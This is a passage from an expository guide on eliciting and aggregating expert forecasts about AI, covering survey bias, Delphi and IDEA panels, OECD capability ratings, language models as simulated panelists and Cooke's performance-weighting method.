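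Weighting can correct for this. If lab employees make up 8% of respondents and should make up 18%, each of their answers counts 2.25 times (18/8). Answers from people with ties to effective altruism count half. Adjusting for one characteristic changes the shares of the others, so pollsters adjust for each in turn and repeat until all the shares roughly match their targets. This method is called raking. Murphy and colleagues report that raking left their main results almost unchanged.

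That is reassuring about the measured characteristics, but weighting works only if the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't. A researcher who expects to automate the whole laboratory within two years might not spend 44 minutes (the median for experts) on a survey about 2040. Giving more weight to colleagues who did answer would not recover that researcher's opinion.

A survey's possible error is large when few people respond. Suppose 15% of the experts contacted reply, and half of those who reply, or 7.5% of everyone contacted, hold some opinion. If the organiser knows nothing about the other 85%, the true share of contacted experts who hold that opinion could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%. Nobody expects an error that big, but ruling it out takes evidence about the people who didn't reply.

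Recruitment methods can also bias a panel. LEAP's invitees recommended others, which led to 172 more invitations. Recommendations reach people whom lists miss, but people tend to recommend those they know and respect. Paying busy experts helps keep them involved, and LEAP offers $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. Even so, the number completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% before the third.

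A commissioner can check most of this without knowing much about AI:

- Write down which groups the panel should contain before naming anyone, and ask people from both camps who is missing.
- Require the organiser to report, for each group, how many people it invited, how many replied and how many finished.
- Compare respondents with invitees on whatever might go with their opinions, such as employer, source of funding, seniority and country. Publish the results with and without weights.
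- Have members declare jobs, shares and grants, then recalculate without those who stand to gain. If the answer hardly moves, the conflict of interest did little damage.
- Telephone a random sample of those who didn't reply and put one or two of the main questions to them.
- Give two wordings of an important question to random halves of the panel.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, says that institutions that forecast AI should be independent of the companies whose future they predict. It also recommends recruiting econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, because the field draws on too few disciplines.

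### The surveys of AI conference authors

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the best-known surveys of AI researchers. She and her colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. In the summer of 2022, 738 people took part, 17% of those contacted. For the October 2023 survey, the team added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

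The surveys asked about the arrival of machines better than humans at everything, and did so in two ways. One version defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other called an occupation fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply, and asked when this would be true of all occupations. Both told respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined answers put a 50% chance at these dates:

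| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The dates for tasks and occupations were more than 60 years apart in every round. They should be close together, because occupations such as surgery are made up of tasks, and a machine that does every task better than humans should be able to do a surgeon's job. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because Grace and colleagues put many questions only to random subsets of them. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations.

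Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate may well choose a later date for all occupations.

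A smaller change of wording also had a big effect. Half of the respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years ahead among respondents who gave years and 34 years ahead among those who gave probabilities.

The result also depends on how the answers are combined into a single curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that this takes two steps, fitting a probability distribution to each response and then combining the distributions, and that both involve judgment. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a type of skewed curve, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the averaged curve reaches 50%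 in 2040, though neither believes the chance is even. The 2047 date likewise comes from the averaged curve, and few respondents may have had that year in mind.

The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys got much attention, and ChatGPT was released between the two. The change in conferences does not seem to explain the shift, because the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Forecasts for specific abilities moved much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Of 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

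Critics have focused on the survey's questions about danger, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. Respondents who had thought more about AI risks did give higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so having too many of them in the sample would have raised the figures. But only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues also offered payment, revealed little about the subject in their invitations, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. These are good precautions, but they cannot show what the 85% who did not respond believed.

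Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon", and in early 2026 the RAND report still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The dates forecast in the 2023 survey reflect what researchers thought in October 2023 and are a poor guide to what the same people would say after the mathematical results of 2026.

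### The 76% who doubted scaling

AAAI reported in March 2025 that 76% of survey respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Sceptics often cite this figure as evidence that the field thinks language models are a dead end.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory. About 20% were students. AAAI opened the survey to its whole community and let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. The 76% therefore describes only the people who chose to answer about general intelligence, and there may have been far fewer than 475 of them. In the chapter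 on robots, AAAI warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind.

The statement's phrase "current AI approaches" also covers everything the field was doing, though The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented the statement as being about language models. The statement concerns only scaling, so a researcher who expected a new method to produce general intelligence within ten years could still tick "very unlikely". Many respondents apparently had other methods in mind. Of those who answered about reasoning, 62% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

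"Unlikely" is also hard to convert into a number. On one question in their own survey, Grace and colleagues defined "unlikely" as 10–40% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. If AAAI's respondents used the words that way, many of the 76% may have thought scaling alone had a one in three chance of succeeding, which a government could hardly ignore.

The result still deserves some weight, since the language researchers surveyed in 2022 also had little faith in scaling alone. A policymaker cannot use either survey to determine when powerful systems will arrive, or whether "scaling up current approaches" covers the models of late 2026, which differ from those of early 2025 in more than size.

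### What LEAP gains by asking the same people again

Grace's surveys drew a new sample each time. LEAP surveys the same people roughly every month with five or six questions, so it can directly measure whether they change their minds. Over the first three waves, experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words explaining their answers.

In the summer of 2025, LEAP panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040. They answered the same question again in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Each time, they divided their probabilities among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a level 7 technology ("of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("of the century"), and agriculture is level 9 ("of the millennium"). Forecasting Research Institute staff compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters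 who completed both waves.

The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. These changes are modest given how quickly AI systems improved over those nine months. Some individual forecasts moved much more than the averages, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by that much. The comparison covers the same people, so newcomers cannot have caused the shift, but those who stayed for nine months may differ from those who left.

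In the same wave, panelists also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

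The median answer of 2050 is the year by which experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving, assuming it arrives this century. A person who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of that assumption holding at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It would reach 50% in about 2057, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The panel also decides when AGI has arrived, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise it should give a later year than the one in which they expect it to exist.

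The difference between 2047 in Grace's survey and 2050 in LEAP doesn't show that experts' expectations moved back by three years, because the two projects asked different people different questions and combined the answers differently. Grace's question included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than humans, which makes it harder to satisfy in most respects.

Repeating a survey lets outsiders see which forecasts go out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for instance, the median expert expected a score of 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one recent set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

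### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

When a panel's forecasts cover a wide range, there are two possible reasons. Each expert may be unsure, or the experts may be fairly sure of different things. A result called the law of total variance separates the two. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Imagine choosing an expert, *J*, at random and then drawing an outcome, *X*, from that expert's distribution. The variance of *X* is:

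Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *J*)] + Var(E[*X* | *J*])

E stands for the average. The first term on the right is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures how uncertain the experts are on average. The second is the variance of their means, which measures how much they disagree with each other.

Suppose two advisers to the benefits agency forecast the percentage of reworded claims that the model will decide wrongly. One expects 10% and the other 22%, each with a standard deviation of 6 points, so each forecast has a variance of 6², or 36. Their means are each 6 points from the midpoint of 16%, so disagreement between the advisers adds another 36, half of the total variance of 72. If both advisers were more confident, with standard deviations of 2 points, the variance of each forecast would fall to 4, and disagreement would account for 36 of 40, or 90%.

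Across all the LEAP questions that let experts express a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. A minister who consults one expert, even one who reports an honest range, will on average miss about half of the variance in the panel. If discussion brought all the experts to the same central estimate without making them any surer, about half of the variance would remain.

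The balance between each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts can change with the time horizon. In LEAP, experts forecast what share of American working hours generative AI would assist. The standard deviation of the combined forecasts rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030, while the part due to each expert's own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. Experts were less sure about 2030, but the differences between their central estimates grew faster than their uncertainty did.

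These percentages depend on who is on the panel. An organiser who invites only people who believe in scaling will find less disagreement, and may mistake it for agreement in the field. The percentages also depend on how well experts judge their own uncertainty, since overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which makes disagreement look like a larger part of the total. The calculation also relies on assumptions about the extremes of each person's distribution, because LEAP asked for only three quantiles (25%, 50% and 75%).

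For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy up to 2050. Respondents gave their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, which avoided LEAP's confusion between a probability and a share of votes. They also forecast economic outcomes both overall and under each scenario.

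This design can separate disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about its effects. Suppose one economist expects average growth of 3.2% a year and another expects 2.2%. They might agree that growth would be 4% after rapid progress and 2% otherwise, but the first gives rapid progress a 60% chance and the second 10%. Or they might both give it a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but the first expects rapid progress to bring growth of 8% and the second 3%. Better evidence about AI progress would do much to close the gap between their forecasts only in the first case.

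Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly like that in the second case. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet the median forecast of annual growth was only 2.5% in every group, somewhat above the usual official projections. If progress was rapid, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults working or seeking work from 62% to 55% by 2050. They also saw a much wider range of plausible outcomes. A finance ministry that wants to narrow this range would learn more from studying how businesses and workers respond to capable AI than from adding another computer scientist to its panel.

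I would not rely too heavily on that result, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different systems in 2050, and the calculation treats the resulting gap as a disagreement about economics. The sample of AI company staff was also small, with 27 people from about 2,200 invitations, some of them duplicates.

Karger and colleagues also found, as LEAP had, that disagreement was greater within groups than between them. RAND's report likewise notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. A panel with one economist, one developer and one evaluator may therefore look balanced while missing most of the disagreement. An organiser would do better to recruit several people from each group who are known to disagree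 with one another.

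## Running a Delphi panel on AI capabilities

Letting experts respond to one another before they give their final answers is usually better than just averaging their first ones, because some experts will know things that others don't, and some will have misread the question. But in an open meeting, people tend to defer to the best-known person and find it hard to abandon an opinion they have just defended in public. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to keep the exchange of information while removing this social pressure. Experts answer anonymously in repeated rounds, see a summary of the group's answers after each one, and may revise their own.

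### A Delphi, round by round

Suppose the benefits agency asks five experts what percentage of reworded claims the model will decide wrongly in the December 2027 audit. The organiser first sends everyone the same briefing, with the exact wording of the question, the rule for settling it and the results of any earlier tests.

In the first round, each expert privately gives a number and the reasons for it. Suppose the answers are 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 27%. A facilitator then sends everyone the numbers and reasons, without names. The expert who said 27% has tested a similar model and reports that it often lost track of who was claiming when the text switched between "I" and "my partner".

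In the second round, the experts can keep or change their answers, and the facilitator asks anyone still far from the median to explain why. A third round repeats the process with the new answers. The organiser then reports the median or the average, and how far apart the experts remain.

Answers usually move closer together between rounds, but that doesn't show they are becoming more accurate. If the experts ignore the reasons and each move halfway towards the first median, 8%, their new answers are 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 17.5%. The range halves, from 23 points to 11.5, but the median stays the same. If the audit later finds 25%, the median was wrong by 17 points in both rounds. The average got worse, falling from 11% to 9.5%, and the one expert who was nearly right moved away from the correct answer.

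If the report about "my partner" instead persuades the other four to each move halfway towards 27%, their estimates become 15.5%, 16.5%, 17.5% and 18.5%. The spread from lowest to highest is again 11.5 points, so someone who saw only the spread could not tell the two panels apart. But the median is now 17.5%, only 7.5 points from the truth. A Delphi improves the median when the experts who know less move more than those who know more. This is much more likely if they can read reasons as well as numbers, although a persuasive reason can still be wrong.

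Experiments suggest that the method generally helps. In 1999 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other methods on questions with known answers. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. Compared with groups that simply talked, it was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. They found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured procedures. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and often gave participants only a numerical summary, so they are a weak guide to how well a panel of specialists would assess language models. They do suggest that adding a second round is unlikely to do much harm.

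### The IDEA variant

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts first investigate the question and answer it privately, as in a Delphi. They then discuss their answers in a facilitated meeting, usually online. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser aggregates these mathematically. The meeting is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree. In the full version, they also answer calibration questions, and the organiser weights their estimates by their performance on these.

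IDEA also has its own way of asking for a number, in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts consider unusually good and bad outcomes before they settle on a best guess. The fourth step lets them choose a range they find natural and then say how sure they are of it, instead of working out a 90% range.

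The organiser needs to adjust the ranges before comparing them, because experts will have chosen different confidence levels. One simple way is to scale each range in proportion to its confidence level. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 10% for the reworded claims, with a range of 5% to 20% and 60% confidence. To get an approximate 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60. The lower end becomes 10 − 5 × 80/60, or about 3.3%, and the upper end becomes 10 + 10 × 80/60, or about 23.3%. This correction is rough, because an expert's range may not widen in proportion to confidence.

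### The OECD's panels on human tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried several of these methods on AI capabilities. It wanted to tell policymakers in education and employment how AI compared with human skills. Existing benchmarks covered narrow tasks, and many gave no comparison with people, so the OECD took tests written for humans and asked computer scientists whether AI could answer each question. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the method changed between 2016 and 2022.

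| Study | Test | Procedure | What experts had to imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 pilot | Survey of Adult Skills | Two-day meeting in person | A team with one year and $1 million adapts current techniques to the test |
| 2021 follow-up | Survey of Adult Skills | Survey, then online meeting | The same |
| 2022 school study | PISA science test | Survey, then online meeting; new experts did only the survey | A single system that the expert outlines, using existing techniques |
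| 2022 work study | Occupational tasks | Survey, then online meeting | Any amount of development, using established techniques |

PISA is the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The OECD ran a second follow-up on adult skills in 2022, again with a survey and a meeting.

A core group of 10 to 15 experts took part in the pilot and its follow-up. In the pilot, they answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether current AI could solve each of 113 test questions. Where no finished product existed, technology was meant to count as "current" if it could be developed within a year for $1 million, but some experts thought this budget unrealistic. Experts also interpreted the task differently, with some judging only whether a system could answer these particular questions and others treating the questions as a sample of a broad ability, such as everyday arithmetic.

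For the later studies, the OECD wrote a document explaining what each test measured, what made a question hard and how examiners scored it, with sample questions. It also began asking experts, "How confident are you that your AI system could carry out this task?" Experts gave a probability or ticked "Don't know", and could add their reasons. A probability gives more information than "maybe", though a middling one could still mean that the task was at the edge of what AI could do or that the expert didn't know the research.

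#### Recruiting a larger panel

For the school test, the OECD also tried to find out whether a much larger panel was feasible and would give different answers. It selected 170 experienced computer scientists in 19 countries, 119 of them recommended by its core experts, and advertised to graduate students. Baret and colleagues put the number of people approached at 189 or more, of whom 33 completed the survey.

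Of the 189 people counted, 33 completed the survey, a response rate of about 17%. That rate makes recruitment look easier than it was, because the 189 includes only the 19 students who replied to the advertisement, not everyone who saw it. Fifteen of the 33 who finished were students. Of the 170 experienced researchers, 44 answered the first e-mail and 18 completed the survey, or about 11%.

The OECD randomly divided the 44 into four groups of 11. It offered one group €800, another co-authorship of a report, a third both, and the fourth nothing. More than half of those offered only money finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship, and offering both worked best. When the OECD asked participants why they had taken part, interest in the test was the strongest motive. The groups were tiny, but an organiser who can offer only one incentive should probably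 choose money. Even money may not attract people from companies, who often worried about revealing business secrets.

Baret and colleagues conclude that large surveys of this kind would be very hard to repeat every few years, if they are feasible at all. But the studies suggested that a small group gives similar overall results.

#### Experts who never revised their ratings

After each survey, the core experts met online for three hours to discuss the results. They exchanged references to recent research and said many times how they would now change a rating. The OECD invited them to change their ratings in the survey, but none did, and it dropped the option from later studies.

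Baret and colleagues suggest that the experts may have felt they had already given their revised opinions aloud. Going back through a long list of questions also takes time. Without new ratings, the numbers on file came from before the discussion, and the experts no longer believed some of them. The organisers had to piece together the group's final view from what people had said. A Delphi with one round of ratings is in effect a survey followed by a meeting. To get a second round, an organiser could ask for new ratings before the meeting ends, and only on the ten or twenty questions where the panel is most divided.

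The OECD's simplest measure of agreement was whether more than half of the experts, or two thirds, gave the same rating. It also measured how widely the ratings were spread. These measures can overstate agreement, because experts who mostly say "yes" will often agree by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. Suppose two experts each say "yes" to 80 of 100 questions and "no" to the rest. If they assigned those answers at random, they would still agree on about 68 questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the OECD's studies, kappa was generally low.

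#### Numeracy: split ratings and shared reasons

According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, the expert ratings in the 2021 follow-up implied that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. Agreement among the experts had improved since 2016 on literacy but not on numeracy.

Baret and colleagues report that the experts' written reasons and discussion showed overall agreement about what AI could do with the numeracy questions, even though their ratings disagreed. One cause was uncertainty about what the ratings covered. Suppose two experts both believe that a team could build a system for these particular questions within a year, but that no system could yet handle every sort of everyday calculation. If one rates the narrow system and the other rates the broad one, they will answer "yes" and "no" despite agreeing about the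 technology. A clearer question would probably help them more than another round of ratings.

The experts also knew different research. Some questions combined text with pictures, and a specialist in language may not have known how far computer vision had come. Disagreements that come from such gaps are worth discussing in a meeting, since another panelist may know the missing research.

The experts may not really have agreed. The OECD regarded consensus as highly desirable, and its own staff interpreted the discussion. People in a friendly meeting may also let pass a statement they would not endorse in writing. Having the experts revise their ratings privately, with clearer wording, would have given better evidence of whether they agreed.

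### From ratings to benchmarks

The OECD eventually moved away from asking experts to rate test questions. The ratings were expensive to collect and still varied considerably after several changes of wording. The experts had also kept basing their judgments on the results of benchmarks and competitions, so it made sense to use those results directly. Experts stayed on the project, but they now chose and interpreted measurements instead, and helped write scales that a policymaker could understand.

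In June 2025 this work produced the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each has a five-level scale, with full human equivalence at the top, and a short description of what a system at each level can do accurately and consistently. The technical chapters had 32 authors and another 25 expert reviewers. They placed the AI of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

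Those ratings are now badly out of date. The OECD finalised them in November 2024 and published them as a beta version. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledged that they needed updating for the systems of 2025 and said this was planned for early 2026. Old ratings can also distort a measure the OECD has since built of each occupation's exposure to AI, which compares the job's requirements with the nine scales. If a rating is a level too low, the gap between AI and the job looks larger than it is.

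Switching to benchmarks also leaves much to judgment. The OECD notes that adequate benchmarks for the higher levels often don't exist, so a score can show that a system has passed level 2 while experts still disagree about whether it has reached level 4. They must also decide whether a benchmark represents an ability or only a narrow part of it, much the same question that divided the numeracy panel.

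### A three-round study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi, in which the later rounds did take place. It concerns the harm AI might do more than what AI can do. For example, the panel estimated how much harm might come from "dangerous capabilities", but not when models would acquire them.

The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries. Some joined by invitation or through colleagues, and others volunteered. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) took part. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three.

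The experts considered 24 risks, such as fraud, loss of privacy and the concentration of power. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no further measures specific to AI, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. In the later rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and one another's anonymous comments.

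With no further measures, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for cyberattacks and weapons (21.0%). With pragmatic measures, both of these probabilities fell to about 12%. Five risks still stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn that these averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Their panelists are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The definition of "catastrophic" is also broad. It includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy, so two experts who both wrote 20% may have been thinking of very different events.

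Readers also can't combine the 18 probabilities into an overall risk, because one disaster could count under several categories. If each probability were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. With overlapping categories, it might be little higher than the chance of the most likely single risk. The researchers didn't ask for this overall probability, and they caution readers against inferring that it is high.

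The effect of the second and third rounds is hard to judge because the main paper reports the experts' final answers but not how much those answers had changed. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but also let experts keep an old answer without reconsidering it. The data are public, so other researchers can examine the changes between rounds.

On severity questions, experts saw an AI-generated summary of the comments, followed by the comments themselves. Busy panelists may have read only the summary, in which case any slant in it would have affected many more people than a single expert's opinion could.

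The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and a majority chose the median. (The paper defines that majority as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another.) They found consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3, and concluded that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

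The way medians work on this scale may explain some of this difference. If the median is 5, the highest possible answer, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, so the panel has already met most of the second condition. But a panel can have a median of 3 when only a fifth of its members chose 3.

### Confidence and consensus in a cyber-risk panel

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used IDEA to estimate how AI of different abilities would change the risk from cyberattacks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each question described a benchmark task and asked the experts to suppose that it was the hardest one the AI could solve. Answers in this form can stay useful as models improve, because the organiser only has to look up which tasks the newest model solves. But the format made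 the work heavy. In each of two rounds, each expert gave up to 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. Superforecasters led the discussion between rounds.

Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. An expert who knows as much as their colleagues but gives a very different answer should probably suspect a mistake and give a wider range. For each expert, they compared the width of the ranges with the distance between the best guesses and the group's average. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the widest ranges always go with the greatest distances and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The experts' scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, while others were about as confident either way.

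A low score doesn't prove that someone is a poor judge. An expert who has seen unpublished evidence should be confident even when everyone else disagrees, and the whole group may be wrong, as Murray and colleagues point out. The score is most useful for deciding whom to question. If an expert is very sure and far from the others, the facilitator should find out what that person knows. With language models, the expert may well know about an unreleased system.

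Some experts in the study also made simple mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. An organiser can catch such answers between rounds by asking whether the expert meant them.

### Language models as panelists

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for trying language models as substitutes for human experts, which is that few people know both AI and a particular kind of risk well. Time and cost are further reasons. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge hundreds of dollars an hour. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the whole panel with language models. Five copies of a model each received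 a description of a different expert to imitate, such as an analyst of malicious software or a compliance officer. The five copies gave estimates and reasons, another copy summarised these, and the five then revised their estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They took published tables of AI systems' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the remaining scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

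The panels' accuracy collapsed when the names of the systems and benchmarks were hidden. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores became negative, as it does for anyone who guesses close to the average of the visible scores, because hiding a high score lowers that average. Most of the accuracy returned when the system names were revealed. The panels therefore relied heavily on what the models had learned about the reputations of named systems, and a new system has no reputation yet. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the system whose score was hidden had outperformed all the others, which is the case a government most needs to know about.

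The second test compared the simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier cybersecurity study, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel, so it was much further from the other. The simulated panels also came close to the human medians on most of the probabilities from the nine-person cyber-risk panel, but differed more on open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers. On a study of melting ice sheets, the simulated panels' estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half those of the human experts.

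Five simulated experts are also much less varied than five people. On the cyber-risk questions, personas on a panel using a single model differed by only 2.4 points on average in the first round, and by 0.5 points after seeing the summary. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 points afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz advise against treating a panel's final spread as a measure of uncertainty, and recommend looking at first-round answers and differences between models.

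Simulated panels have further problems when the subject is language models themselves. A model learns about AI largely from what researchers, journalists and companies have written, so if it agrees with human experts, it may just be repeating them. If the published discussion has underestimated progress, the simulated panel will probably do the same. GPT-5.1's training data stopped in September 2024, so its only information about later systems came from the briefing. A company that trains a model can also influence how it describes AI, including the company's own products. Using models from competing companies reduces the effect of any one company's influence but does little about the other problems.

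Simulated panelists seem more useful for testing questions than for answering them. In the comparison with the cyber-risk panel, both simulated panels gave strangely low answers to a question about payments. Their written reasoning showed that four out of five panelists in each had averaged over all victims, including those who paid nothing, although the question was meant to cover only those who paid. After Lorenz and Fritz stated this explicitly, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could test a draft question on several models in an afternoon and correct this kind of ambiguity before human experts see it.

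### Signs that a Delphi has gone wrong

Most failures leave traces in the records, provided that the organiser keeps everyone's answers from every round. Someone who receives a finished report can ask for those answers and look for the following:

- The panel converged because people left. Suppose six of ten experts say 10% and four say 40%, for an average of 22%. If two of those who said 40% drop out, the average falls to 17.5% and the panel looks more united, though nobody has changed their mind. Recalculating the first round with only those who finished will reveal this.
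- Answers moved towards the median, but nobody mentions a new fact or argument. The experts may have been deferring to the majority, or just tired of the survey.
- Hardly anyone changed an answer. They may all have had good reasons to stay put, but it's worth checking how many of them opened the later surveys and how long they spent on them.
- The organiser kept adding rounds until the panel agreed, or chose the definition of consensus after seeing the answers. Both should be fixed before the first round.
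- Experts' ranges became much narrower without any new evidence. Hearing others say the same thing can make people more confident without making them more accurate.
- Experts in the minority don't recognise their own arguments in the summary. The facilitator can prevent this by showing them a draft before it goes to the rest of the panel.

If the panel is large enough, the organiser can also test whether the exchange of views had any effect. The organiser randomly selects a third of the experts, who can revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. If their answers shift as far as the others' and in the same direction, the feedback probably wasn't what changed people's minds.

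## Weighting experts by their performance

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives the most influence to the experts who have done best on calibration questions, whereas in a Delphi panel the most persuasive experts have the most influence. Cooke, a mathematician, developed the method at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Its name comes from classical hypothesis testing, because it treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and checks how well they fit the facts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred panels that have used it, on subjects such as volcanoes, public health and aviation.

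### From quantiles to weights

Each expert answers both the calibration questions and the target questions by giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

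The organiser counts how many true answers fell in each interval and works out how surprising those counts would be if the expert's probabilities were right. In Colson and Cooke's simplified example, an expert should expect one out of ten true answers to fall outside the 5–95% range. The chance of three or more falling outside is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. The full score uses all four intervals, so an expert whose medians are always too low also scores badly, even if every true answer is within the 5–95% range.

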